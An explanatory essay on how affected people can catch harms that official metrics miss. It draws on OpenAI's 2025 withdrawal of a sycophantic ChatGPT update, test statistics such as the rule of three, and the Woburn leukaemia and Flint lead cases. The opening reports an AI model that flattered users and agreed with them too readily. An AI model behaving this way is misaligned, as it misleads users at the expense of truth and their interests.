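# Affected users as a check on AI when official metrics look fine

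## How a metric can look fine while people are harmed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that did well in the company's tests and that a small group of trial users liked. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with them too readily, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

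Institutions usually judge whether something is safe or working by a number, such as the lead level in a city's water, the share of patients who recover, or an AI model's score on a test. Such an *official metric* can be accurate about what it measures and still miss serious harm, and the people harmed are sometimes the first to notice. This raises the questions of how far they can serve as a check on the institution's figures, and what has to happen to their complaints before anyone should act on them. These questions are older than AI. The sociologist Phil Brown used the term *popular epidemiology* for lay people gathering health data and enlisting experts to explain and stop a disease in their community.

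### Two kinds of evidence

AI companies rely heavily on two official metrics. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score models, usually before release. In an *A/B test*, the company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. For ChatGPT, this means comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and patterns of use. An A/B test records users' clicks and return visits, but mostly doesn't record what a conversation led them to do the following week.

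The other kind of evidence starts with a *report*, one person's account of a harm or fault that they believe a system caused. A *signal* is a pattern in reports strong enough to justify investigation. The term comes from drug safety. *What is a signal?*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, describes a signal as essentially a hypothesis, usually drawn from more than one report, and warns that it does not establish cause. One reason is that a count of reports cannot be turned into a rate without the *denominator*, the number of people exposed. Another is *under-reporting*, the gap between the harms that happen and the harms that people report.

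People who report problems with an AI system may be *affected users*, who use it themselves, or *affected third parties*, who bear its effects without using it. *Appendix A* from NIST, the US standards agency, makes much the same distinction between end users and affected individuals or communities, who need not interact with the system. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who has never opened a chatbot but whose insurance claim an AI system decides. An A/B test among users will not pick up that person's experience.

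### Five ways a correct metric misses harm

Most metrics are proxies, which means they count something that is easy to count and usually tracks what matters. A housing office, for example, might set up a chatbot for tenants and mark a problem as solved if the tenant does not write again within a week. This would count tenants who give up as well as those who get the repair, so a worse chatbot could score better. AI benchmarks have this weakness too, and OpenAI describes its pre-release evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

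An average can hide harm to a small group even when the institution measures the right thing. Suppose an emergency service uses software to transcribe a million calls a year, and 2% of the calls come from people with an accent that the software handles badly. It garbles 40% of those calls and 1% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 98.2%. An update raises the error rate for calls in that accent to 50% and halves the rate for the rest. Overall accuracy rises to 98.5%, but the software now garbles 2,000 more calls in that accent each year.

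Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the arithmetic behind this. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a sum over all the requests x that someone might make:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

P(x) is how often request x comes up in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. F depends on the program and P on who is using it, so two people with identical software can face very different failure rates. The average over all users may not describe either person's experience.

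The same formula shows what goes wrong when the sampling leaves out the worst places. A test set has its own P, which may be very different from that of real use. If a regulator checks mobile phone coverage only from a van on the main roads, and the villages without reception are all off those roads, every reading will be accurate but the survey will miss those villages. AI tests can miss languages in the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language uncommon in the model's training data. A team that tests only in English would miss these failures.

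Some harms appear only after the measurement has ended. A school might judge a tutoring app by quiz scores at the end of each lesson. The scores might rise all term, and the school might discover in June that pupils who relied on the app cannot do the work without it. Parikh and colleagues criticize research on AI and health for a similar reason, since most of it measures one task over a short period. They compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Relying on short-term measurements also contributed to the problem with the ChatGPT update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

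Finally, an institution can loosen its definition of success. For example, a railway might report 80% punctuality when it counts a train as punctual if it arrives within five minutes of the timetable. If it extends the limit to fifteen minutes, it might report 93%, even though no train runs any faster. Both figures are correct, but anyone with the old definition and the arrival times can show that the service hasn't improved. That requires the railway to release them.

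### What a clean test record rules out

Even a well-chosen metric can miss rare harm. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and none of them shows any harm. The true rate of harm may still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned fellow surgeons about this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming operations with no complications. They recommended the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, which is 0.3% for the 1,000 conversations.

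The rule takes only a few lines to derive. If each conversation has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. With 1,000 clean conversations the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, and it may be zero. But a rate of nearly 0.3% would also be compatible with the test, and among 100 million users who have one such conversation each, that would be up to 300,000 people. (ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so for ChatGPT the figure would be 1.5 million.)

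| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the rate | People affected among 100 million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

Ten times as much testing makes the bound ten times lower. To lower it to one person in 100 million, testers would need 300 million conversations with no harm found, more than most products will have before launch.

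*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. The bound is higher for a subgroup because it includes fewer conversations. If only 50 of the 1,000 test conversations involved teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 3/50, or 6%.

All this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other, which is often not the case. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each model each prompt three times. No failures appeared in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairings, and a small subset of pairings produced most of the failures. When failures cluster like this, testing 1,000 prompts three times each provides much less information than testing 3,000 separate prompts. An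 update to the model can also make the old tests irrelevant, and the bound would then no longer apply.

Developers can estimate how often rare failures happen without running a huge number of tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model trained to avoid a particular security mistake in code. Two thousand runs typically produced no mistakes, which wasn't enough to establish a failure rate, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped. They instead push the model towards the mistake until it becomes common, measure the rate there, and extrapolate back to the normal model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of reference values from direct measurement. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the test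 prompts most likely to produce a bad behaviour to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

So a tester can still find a failure that is rare. But both methods, like the rule of three, require somebody to have named the failure first. If graders read 1,000 conversations looking for instructions on building weapons and find none, the 0.3% bound applies only to those instructions. A conversation in which the chatbot talks someone out of taking their medication would pass the check, and grading a million more conversations the same way wouldn't catch it. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers of a study that reports zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency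 to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

### What reports add, and where they mislead

The main strength of user reports is that people can report a harm without having a category for it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case on this strength, arguing that people bring their own work, language and circumstances to a system and so run into "unknown unknowns" that its makers did not think to test. Reports also keep coming from real use after launch, at a scale no test team can match. Even a single authentic transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous advice proves that the chatbot can give it, whatever its benchmark score.

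Complaints don't prove much about how often a harm occurs. Five hundred would be alarming from 10,000 users but might be trivial from 100 million. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official drug safety guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The guidance has them use the rule of three instead, even though it can make a side effect look more common than it is.

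Report counts can't be compared directly between groups, because people choose whether to report. Suppose younger users file 300 reports and older users file 100. If younger users report one harm in ten and older users report one in a hundred, then older users suffered more harms, 10,000 against 3,000. Some people never report because they don't know they can, find the form too much trouble, or haven't connected the harm with the system. Others exaggerate, repeat what they have read, or organise a campaign. Dai and colleagues concede that reports could be too noisy or too biased to use, and think only running a real system would settle the question.

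Users can be right that something went wrong but mistaken about the cause. Suppose an illness strikes one adult in 10,000 every month, with or without chatbots. Among a chatbot's 100 million users, that makes 10,000 new cases a month, and some of those people will sincerely blame the chatbot. A large user base can turn a tiny failure rate into 300,000 victims, but it also guarantees thousands of coincidences, and the people affected can't tell the two apart from their own experience.

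A company's own records help with some of this, though less than one might hope. Parikh and colleagues observe that usage logs cover only active users and leave out everyone who was not exposed. They liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. To tell harm from coincidence, an investigator needs to compare users with similar non-users, or the weeks before an update with the weeks after.

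### What a channel has to do

Any channel for these reports therefore has to collect them, including from people who would not post in public, and pool them, because a hundred similar bad experiences might show a pattern that one cannot. It also has to investigate the reports by finding a denominator, such as the total number of users, and testing other explanations. The findings then have to reach someone with the power to change or withdraw the product. Dai and colleagues' proposal for *aggregated individual reporting* (AIR) likewise ties pooled reports about a single AI system to action.

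The investigation is usually the hardest of the four for outsiders. The company that runs a chatbot knows how many people use it and when the model changed, and it can search the logs. An outside group may have little beyond the reports. The company is also the one that can withdraw the product, and the reports contradict its own metric.

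## Woburn: parents who mapped a leukaemia cluster

In 1972 doctors diagnosed Anne Anderson's young son with acute lymphocytic leukaemia. Anderson lived in Woburn, Massachusetts, an industrial city of about 35,000 people 13 miles north-west of Boston. She kept meeting other local families whose children had leukaemia, which is rare, and began to suspect the tap water. According to *Lessons from Woburn*, an account of the residents' campaign, people had complained about its smell, taste and appearance since 1965. The complaints began soon after the city started pumping from two new wells, G and H, which mainly supplied east Woburn. Residents complained to the city and the state health department, but the wells stayed open.

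The wells closed in May 1979, before anyone had counted the leukaemia cases. State officials had found 267 parts per billion of trichloroethylene (TCE), an industrial solvent, in the water, along with smaller amounts of other chemicals. They had no earlier measurements, so nobody could tell how long the chemicals had been there.

Anderson and a local clergyman, Bruce Young, then collected cases of childhood leukaemia and plotted them on a map. In October 1979 Young told the mayor and the press of ten cases in one part of the city over 15 years. John Truman, a Boston specialist in childhood blood diseases, told the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that he had seen six cases since 1972 in a six-block area.

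The state's routine figures were a poor guide to the leukaemia cluster. Massachusetts counted cancer deaths but had no data on new cases, as Parker and Rosen (1981) explain in *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards*, the health department's first study. The death figures showed 13% more cancer deaths in Woburn than expected. For childhood leukaemia, they showed six deaths between 1969 and 1978 against an expected 3.4, a difference that could easily be chance. They left out children who were ill but still alive, while the families' map included both these children and those who had died.

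### The state's first study

Parker and Rosen checked the cases known to Young, Truman and two Boston hospitals against medical records. They dropped five of the 17 reported cases. Two dated from before 1969, one was a lymphoma, and two of the children had not been living in Woburn when they fell ill. That left 12 cases between 1969 and 1979, compared with the 5.3 expected from national rates. Nine were boys, against an expected 3.1. Six of the 12 children lived in or on the edge of one census tract, which had 17% of the city's children.

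The families were therefore right about the excess, though their list needed correcting. To look for a cause, the department compared each sick child with two healthy children of the same age and sex, one living nearby and one in a distant part of Woburn. Interviewers spent 60 to 90 minutes with each family, asking about illnesses, X-rays, parents' jobs, food and pets, among other things. They found no clear difference between the groups. The department concluded that its findings "neither supported nor refuted" the idea that the water was to blame.

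The comparisons could hardly have led to any other conclusion. The nearby children had probably drunk much the same water as the sick ones, so comparing them could reveal little about the water. The distant children made a better comparison, but there were only 12 of them, and the department did not yet have estimates of how much well water each home had received.

### Could it have been luck?

If cases occur independently and a city expects λ of them, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k cases as e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!. For Woburn λ is 5.3, and the chance of 12 or more is what remains after adding up the probabilities of 0 to 11:

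P(12 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−5.3) · 5.3ᵏ / k! ≈ 0.008

This agrees with Parker and Rosen's figure, but it is the right probability only for a city that somebody picked before seeing the cases. Massachusetts has 351 cities and towns. If they were all alike, about three (351 × 0.008) would have an excess this unlikely through luck alone, and there would be a 95% chance of at least one. Parents in those towns would also meet each other in hospital waiting rooms, as the Woburn parents did. Leukaemia is also only one of many diseases that might have caught someone's attention.

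The concentration in one census tract is harder to explain by chance. The probability that at least six of 12 cases fall in a tract with 17% of the children is about 0.9%. A cluster in any of Woburn's six tracts would have been just as alarming, so 5% is a fairer figure. Multiplying this by the probability of the town's overall excess suggests that only about 0.15 towns in Massachusetts would have an excess this large and this concentrated by chance. That figure somewhat overstates the case against luck, because nobody proposed the test until the map had shown the pattern, and the count includes children on the tract's border.

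To settle the matter, somebody needed to find out whether the children who got more of the well water were more likely to fall ill. More calculations on the same 12 cases could not show that.

### The Harvard study

Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) had help from a residents' group, For a Cleaner Environment, with their study, *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*. In 1982 some 235 volunteers surveyed 3,257 households by telephone about pregnancies and children's illnesses. The state's environmental agency had built a model of the city's pipes that estimated, month by month, where the water from wells G and H went. The researchers used this model to give each child an exposure score by adding up the yearly shares of the household's water that came from the two wells.

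The researchers found that children with any exposure to the water had 3.03 times the leukaemia rate of children with none. The two-sided p-value was 0.04, and the paper gave no confidence interval. Working back from the p-value gives a rough 95% interval of 1.05 to 8.7, so the data were compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. They also linked the water to deaths around birth after 1970, to some birth defects, and to kidney and lung disorders.

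The journal printed five comments alongside the paper, most of them critical of its conclusions. In *Comment*, MacMahon (1986) wrote that the researchers had shown only that leukaemia was common in east Woburn, which everyone already knew. A child's total exposure to the water predicted leukaemia less well than whether the child had been exposed at all, though it should have predicted it better if the water was the cause. Measured by total exposure, the risk ratio for the average exposed child was about 2. None of the chemicals was known to cause leukaemia. Of the seven children diagnosed after 1979, only one had drunk any of the water, and most of the seven cases were in west Woburn.

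Ross Prentice, a statistician, showed that the result was fragile, since only 17 cases entered the calculation and leaving out one particular child raised the p-value for total exposure from 0.06 to 0.42. He called the evidence "suggestive, but not strong". Walter Rogan, a government epidemiologist, compared the study to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. Because the cases were already known to cluster in east Woburn, living near the east Woburn post office would also have "predicted" leukaemia. But Rogan found it persuasive that risk rose with the amount of water, provided the model of the pipes was sound.

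The most obvious criticism was of the volunteer interviewers. Six of the 235 came from families of children with leukaemia, and some were suing over the water. Lagakos and colleagues reported that leaving out those six made almost no difference to the results. MacMahon replied that so few interviewers were never likely to make much difference, and that members of the residents' group had also helped to train the others.

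The people answering the telephone survey could also be biased. Shanna Swan and James Robins described a study near the Stringfellow waste site in California. When its researchers checked medical records, they found that two-thirds of the reports of miscarriage and low birth weight from the exposed area were mistaken, but none from the comparison area were. In Woburn the researchers obtained records for 66 of 96 reported disorders and confirmed 62, with no important difference between exposed and unexposed areas. Swan and Robins had no evidence that bias had distorted the Woburn survey, but they did not think this check ruled it out, and they wanted records for every reported case.

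These objections matter much more for the birth defects and childhood illnesses, which came from the telephone survey, than for leukaemia. The leukaemia cases came from hospital registries and the exposure estimates came from the model, so an interviewer's grief or a neighbour's faulty memory would have had little effect on that result. Brown defended the use of volunteers in Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*, saying that the scientists had no budget and could not have done the survey without them.

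### The state's second study

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health studied the question again with more cases and a better model of the pipes. Its *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) covered all 21 children diagnosed between 1969 and 1989. The department matched each with two healthy children from school records by date of birth, sex and race. It reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of exposure among sick children with the odds among healthy ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

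| Period of possible exposure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47 to 14.37 |
| Pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73 to 94.67 |
| Birth to diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28 to 5.05 |
| Whole period | 2.39 | 0.54 to 10.59 |

Every interval includes 1, and the one for pregnancy ranges from a slight protective effect to a ninetyfold increase in risk. But the risk rose with the amount of well water that reached the mother's home during pregnancy, a statistically significant trend (p < 0.05). The department concluded that leukaemia in Woburn was associated with mothers' potential exposure to the water, particularly in pregnancy. It saw no apparent link with the water the children themselves drank.

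This is a clear change from 1981, made possible by better data, but it still isn't proof. In the same study, children with leukaemia were far more likely to have been breast-fed (odds ratio 10.17, interval 1.22 to 84.58), and the department could not explain why. A small study that tests many factors will produce some odd results, and the trend in pregnancy might be one of them. After 1986 Woburn had no new cases until early 1994, which would be expected if the wells had harmed children before birth, but also if a run of bad luck had ended.

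Later research gave less support to the Harvard findings on birth defects. A study by the state and the CDC found that Woburn's rates were generally no different from those in twelve surrounding communities, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health.

### Who has to prove what

Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) uses Woburn to describe how such disputes usually develop. Residents notice illnesses and pollution separately, suspect a connection, and compare notes until they share a view. They question officials and scientists and form a group. Under pressure, the government carries out a study, which usually finds no link. The residents then find their own experts, go to court or protest, and press the authorities to confirm their findings. Woburn followed this path closely, and residents there sued two large companies, W. R. Grace and Beatrice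 Foods.

Brown found that residents and epidemiologists disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Epidemiologists distrusted surveys by volunteers because the volunteers cared about the answer. Residents could reply that the official data had been worse, since for 15 years nobody had measured the solvents or counted new cases of cancer. Epidemiologists also wanted a statistically significant result before they would blame the water, whereas residents thought a cluster of sick children beside polluted wells was reason enough to act.

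Setting a standard of proof means choosing between two errors. A *false positive* is finding a danger that does not exist, and a *false negative* is missing one that does. For a given amount of data, a stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. This trade-off is steep in Woburn, where 5.3 cases were expected. The table gives the chance of each error if a health department investigates only when the count reaches 10, or waits until it reaches 12.

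| Cases needed | False alarm when nothing is wrong | Misses a 50% rise in risk | Misses a doubling of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 72% | 39% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 89% | 63% |

If childhood leukaemia rose by 50% for a decade in a community of this size, a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss the increase almost three times out of four. A finding of "no significant excess" in a small community is therefore weak evidence of safety.

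*Popular epidemiology and health-based social movements*, a set of university course notes, quotes Brown as writing that epidemiologists tend to "err on the side of rejecting environmental causation" and that residents do the opposite. Both can be reasonable, because the errors have different consequences for them. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden C and would prevent a harm L if the danger is real. It is worth taking when the probability of danger is greater than C/L. A parent who thinks a child's leukaemia would be ten thousand times worse than the nuisance of buying bottled water should buy it if the probability is above 0.01%. An official deciding whether to close a city's wells faces a much larger C, and will have to answer for the expense and alarm if the wells turn out to be harmless. Brown told Discover that some health agencies also resist these studies because they don't want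 hundreds more.

Swan and Robins argued that the usual standard made it nearly impossible for a study like Harvard's to convince anyone. If polluted water raises the risk of a disease by 30% to 50%, critics can always suggest a bias that would explain such a small increase. If a study finds a threefold increase, critics call it implausible, because factory workers may absorb about 1,000 times as much TCE as a Woburn resident did without showing such large effects. But few studies had looked at pregnant workers, and none had looked at directly exposed children. A foetus may also be more sensitive than an adult, and the wells may have been dirtier before 1979. Swan and Robins concluded that industry or government should now have to pay for the research to show that the Harvard result was due to bias.

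Waiting for better evidence also means that people go on being harmed in the meantime, as Sandman (1991) points out in *Emerging Communication Responsibilities of Epidemiologists*. Sandman adds that acting too early can also do damage, through needless anxiety and expense and through the risks of whatever replaces the supposed hazard. Epidemiologists were still arguing about this in 2008, when Boffetta and colleagues complained that their field was especially prone to false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replied that the processes they blamed could produce false negatives too.

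Much of the dispute in Woburn becomes easier if different decisions can require different standards of proof. The state closed the wells because they contained solvents. It had no evidence about leukaemia, but it was surely right to act. Making a company pay for a child's death requires much stronger evidence that its chemicals caused the death.

### Most reported clusters lead nowhere

Woburn is also a very unusual case. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations by American health agencies since 1990 into suspected clusters that people had reported. The investigations covered 567 types or groups of cancer, and the agencies confirmed an increase in 72 of these (13%). Only three investigations, including Woburn's, linked the cancers to a suspected exposure, and only one found a clear cause. In that case, in the Charleston area of South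 Carolina, 12 of 19 people with cancer of the lining of the lung had worked at a naval shipyard, where asbestos was already a well-known danger.

This is the best evidence against trusting residents' suspicions, and it is a reason to be cautious about the next map. If the only information is a community's report of a cancer cluster, investigators will probably not find a common environmental cause. About half of the reported concerns were about "all cancers", a vague category, and many diseases with different causes may occur on the same street by chance.

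But the review can't show how many of the clusters had a cause that went unfound, because many of the investigations never looked for one. Illinois accounted for 139 of the 428 investigations, and Goodman and colleagues found that nearly all of those listed no suspected exposure. Some agencies stopped after comparing cancer rates, and in a small town that comparison will usually miss a moderate increase. Goodman and colleagues also left out investigations that began with a known chemical spill and no prior worry about cancer rates. They concluded that current methods have fundamental shortcomings and called for new ones.

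The sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess use the term *undone science* for research that affected people want but that nobody funds or completes. Undark's *Undone Science* describes Avalon, Pennsylvania, where residents had complained since the early 1950s about smoke from a plant that made coke for steelmaking. Officials eventually measured some of the pollutants, and one study found a raised cancer risk, but nobody tracked the residents' illnesses over time. Debbie Blackburn, a nurse who lived nearby, came to suspect that the plant had caused her two sons' autism. She has no evidence that it did, and without a study nobody can tell her whether she is wrong. Undark estimates that there may be hundreds of communities like Avalon for every Woburn or every Flint, the Michigan city where residents retested their own water.

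Measurements can also fail to answer the residents' question. In Norco, Louisiana, state regulators judged the air by eight-hour averages, which smooth out the short bursts of pollution released when a chemical plant starts up or breaks down. One resident compared this to averaging the temperature of water running over your hand when it is boiling for 30 seconds.

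## Flint: residents who retested the water

Authorities in Flint, Michigan, regularly tested tap water for lead, whereas those in Woburn had hardly measured the well water before 1979. Flint officials assured residents in the City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that the city had not exceeded the federal limit since testing began in 1991.

In 2014, state-appointed emergency managers were running Flint, a poor city of about 100,000 people. That April they stopped buying water from Detroit and began using the Flint River, which would save about $5 million over two years while the city waited for a new pipeline. Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* explains that the river water was high in chloride, which corrodes pipes, and that the city did not add the chemicals that normally protect them. Lead from old pipes got into the water. Residents soon complained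 of discoloured water, rashes and hair loss.

### How the lead rule works

The official metric came from the federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991. A water utility collects samples from homes at high risk, mainly those with a lead service line, the pipe that joins a house to the water main. A utility serving more than 100,000 people needs 100 samples, and one serving between 10,001 and 100,000 needs 60. The water must stand in the pipes for at least six hours before sampling. The utility then ranks the results from lowest to highest and takes the one 90% of the way up the list, the *90th percentile*. If it is above the *action level* of 15 parts per billion (ppb), the utility has to warn the public and control pipe corrosion, and it may have to replace lead pipes.

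With 100 samples, a city passes if the 90th result, counting up from the lowest, is no higher than 15 ppb. The ten results above it can be any size, so the city would pass whether those homes had 16 ppb or 13,000. Water under 15 ppb isn't necessarily safe either, because no level of lead is known to be safe, as Flint's officials acknowledged. The rule was a reasonable way to notice that water was corroding a city's pipes, but officials in Flint used it to tell people that they could drink the water.

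The result also depends on testing the right homes. Flint reported that every home it sampled had a lead service line, but officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had one. The city was also supposed to retest the same homes each round, but *Lead Astray*, an investigation by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, found that only 13 of the 71 homes tested in 2015 had been among the 100 tested in 2014. All 13 had low results the first time. The city did not retest the home with the highest result in 2014, 37 ppb of lead. Its owner, Andrew Armstrong, learned of the result from Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech water engineer who was helping residents.

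On 25 June 2015, five days before the deadline, the city had 39 results, and their 90th percentile was over the action level (AL) for lead. A state official emailed the city to say he hoped the remaining samples would be "below the AL for lead". All of them were, and seven came from one stretch of Flushing Road, where the city had replaced the water main in 2007 and had probably replaced lead service lines at the same time. If the homes tested later had been similar to those tested earlier, the chance of every high result falling among the first 39 would have been less than 3%.

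The city's sampling method probably lowered the lead readings as well. The city told residents to run the tap for five minutes before leaving the water to stand, which flushes out water that has been in contact with the lead pipe. It also supplied bottles with narrow necks, which had to be filled slowly, and slow water dislodges less lead. The size of these effects is uncertain. A study in Chicago found somewhat lower lead with flushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. When New York retested its schools without flushing, nine times as many taps exceeded 15 ppb. Edwards's team compared the two methods in 20 Flint homes and found significantly less lead with the city's.

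### The two missing samples

The city ended the round with 71 results, all listed in the American Statistical Association's *Activity Handout*, a classroom exercise. Eight were above the action level of 15 ppb: 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 42, 42 and 104. The next highest were 13 and 11. The 90th percentile falls at rank 63.9 (71 × 0.9). *Beware the Argument*, a statistician's post on the blog Theory meets practice, points out that the rule does not specify what to do when the rank is not a whole number. The nearest rank is the 64th, and that result was 18 ppb, so Flint had exceeded the action level.

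The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality then told the city to remove two results, 104 ppb and 20 ppb. That left 69 results, and 0.9 × 69 is 62.1, so Flint reported the 62nd result, 11 ppb.

| Results counted | Rank | 90th percentile | Share above 15 ppb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 63.9, so the 64th | 18 ppb | 11.3% |
| 70, without either the 104 or the 20 | 63rd | 13 ppb | 10.0% |
| 69, without both | 62.1, so the 62nd | 11 ppb | 8.7% |

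Some statisticians round the rank up or average neighbouring results, which gives up to 19 ppb for the full list of 71 results and 11 to 13 ppb for the shorter list of 69. Whichever method is used, Flint fails with the full list and passes with the shorter one.

The calculation method matters for the middle row, where only one of the two samples is removed. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) reported that Flint would still have been above the limit in that case, at 15.5 ppb. That figure averages the 63rd and 64th results. The rule's own method uses the 63rd result, 13 ppb, which is below the limit. The state therefore needed to be right about only one of the two exclusions for Flint to pass.

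The state had a reason for excluding each result, according to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015). The reading of 20 came from a business, and the rule called for homes. The reading of 104 came from a house with a water filter, and the state excluded such houses because filters can make the result too low. This was a strange reason to throw out the highest result. LeeAnne Walters, who lived in the house, also said that she had disabled the filter before the test, on the city's instructions. Months earlier, an official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the state in an email that high results from Flint "still have to be included". Flint Water Study (2015), the website of Edwards's team, published the email. Elin Betanzo, a former EPA official, said that any site the city had sampled should count, even if it did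 not belong in the sample.

Dan Wyant, the department's director, denied that anyone had dropped the samples on purpose and said the laboratory automatically excluded tests that did not meet the protocol. But there is no sign that anyone checked the 63 low results as carefully. Some of them might have come from businesses, homes with filters or homes without lead pipes. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician of the EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that people often overlook such "inliers". If officials check only the high results, the percentile can only fall, even when every exclusion is correct.

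The margin was also too small to show much about the city. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) points out that few results were near 15 ppb, so deleting a couple of high ones could move the percentile a long way. Even if the 71 homes had been a fair sample, eight high results would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 21%, and six out of 69 with 3% to 18%. Neither count could establish whether more than 10% of such homes had too much lead.

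### LeeAnne Walters's tests

Walters's young sons had developed rashes, and one had stopped growing. The city found 104 ppb of lead in her water in February 2015. In March it found 397 ppb, even though she had flushed the pipes thoroughly. State officials said the lead came from her own plumbing. She knew this was wrong, because someone had stolen the pipes before her family bought the house and the family had put in plastic ones. A blood test in March showed that one of her sons had a high lead level.

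The state had also assured the EPA that Flint was treating its water against corrosion. Walters called the city to check, and officials told her that it was not. She passed this on to Miguel Del Toral, an EPA expert on lead, and when he asked the state again in April, it admitted that Flint was not treating the water for corrosion. Flint Water Study (2015) gives this account in a timeline that Edwards wrote from released emails. Walters's call was probably the most important thing any resident did, because it gave a reason to expect lead throughout the city, which a test of one kitchen tap could not do.

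Edwards then talked Walters through taking 30 samples. They averaged 2,429 ppb of lead, and the highest was 13,200 ppb, above the 5,000 ppb at which water counts as hazardous waste. When the city dug up her service line, Del Toral found it was pure lead.

In June Del Toral set out his concerns in a memo. Brad Wurfel, the state department's spokesman, called it the work of a "rogue employee" and told residents to relax. Edwards (2018), in *The Water Crisis in Flint, Michigan*, says that the head of the EPA's regional office apologised to Flint's mayor for the memo, and that the mayor went on television and encouraged people to drink the water.

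Wurfel also called Walters's house an outlier. He was right that nobody found such extreme levels anywhere else in Flint, and one house could not show how many others had a problem.

### Three hundred kits

In August 2015 Edwards's team and a group of residents distributed 300 sampling kits. The residents had each householder seal and sign the kit to prevent accusations of tampering. Flint Water Study's *Our sampling of 252 homes demonstrates a high lead in water risk* (2015) reported that 84% of the kits had come back, and 271 eventually did. Of these, 45 (17%) had lead levels above 15 ppb. The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb and the highest result was 158 ppb.

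People volunteered their homes for testing, so the sample was not random, and those with brown water or a sick child may have been more eager to take part. The 29 missing kits are not a serious problem, because even if all of them had been clean, 15% of the 300 would have been above the limit. The volunteering could matter more, but if fewer than 10% of all homes in Flint had high lead, the volunteers would have to have been at least two-thirds more likely than the average household to have it.

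The city was supposed to test only high-risk homes, whereas the researchers had no records of where the lead pipes were and accepted whoever volunteered. By the city's own count, fewer than half of Flint's service lines were lead. The city's result should therefore have been higher than the residents' result, but it was less than half as high. The residents' kits could not give an exact rate for Flint, but they were strong evidence that something was wrong with the city's sampling.

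Wurfel replied that Edwards's group "specializes in looking for high lead problems" and found them everywhere it went. This is a reasonable suspicion about an expert, and officials could have tested it by resampling the same homes. Edwards says the department refused to repeat his team's simpler laboratory experiments, which showed river water drawing lead out of solder, even though he sent it the equipment.

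### The children's blood tests

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, examined whether the lead was reaching children. Her team compared blood tests from children under five in 2013, before the switch, with tests from 2015. The published version, *Elevated blood lead levels in children associated with the Flint drinking water crisis* (2016), counted children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which health officials became concerned. Their share rose from 2.4% to 4.9% across Flint, and from 4.0% to 10.6% in the areas with the most lead in the water. It did not change significantly outside the city, where the water supply had stayed the same.

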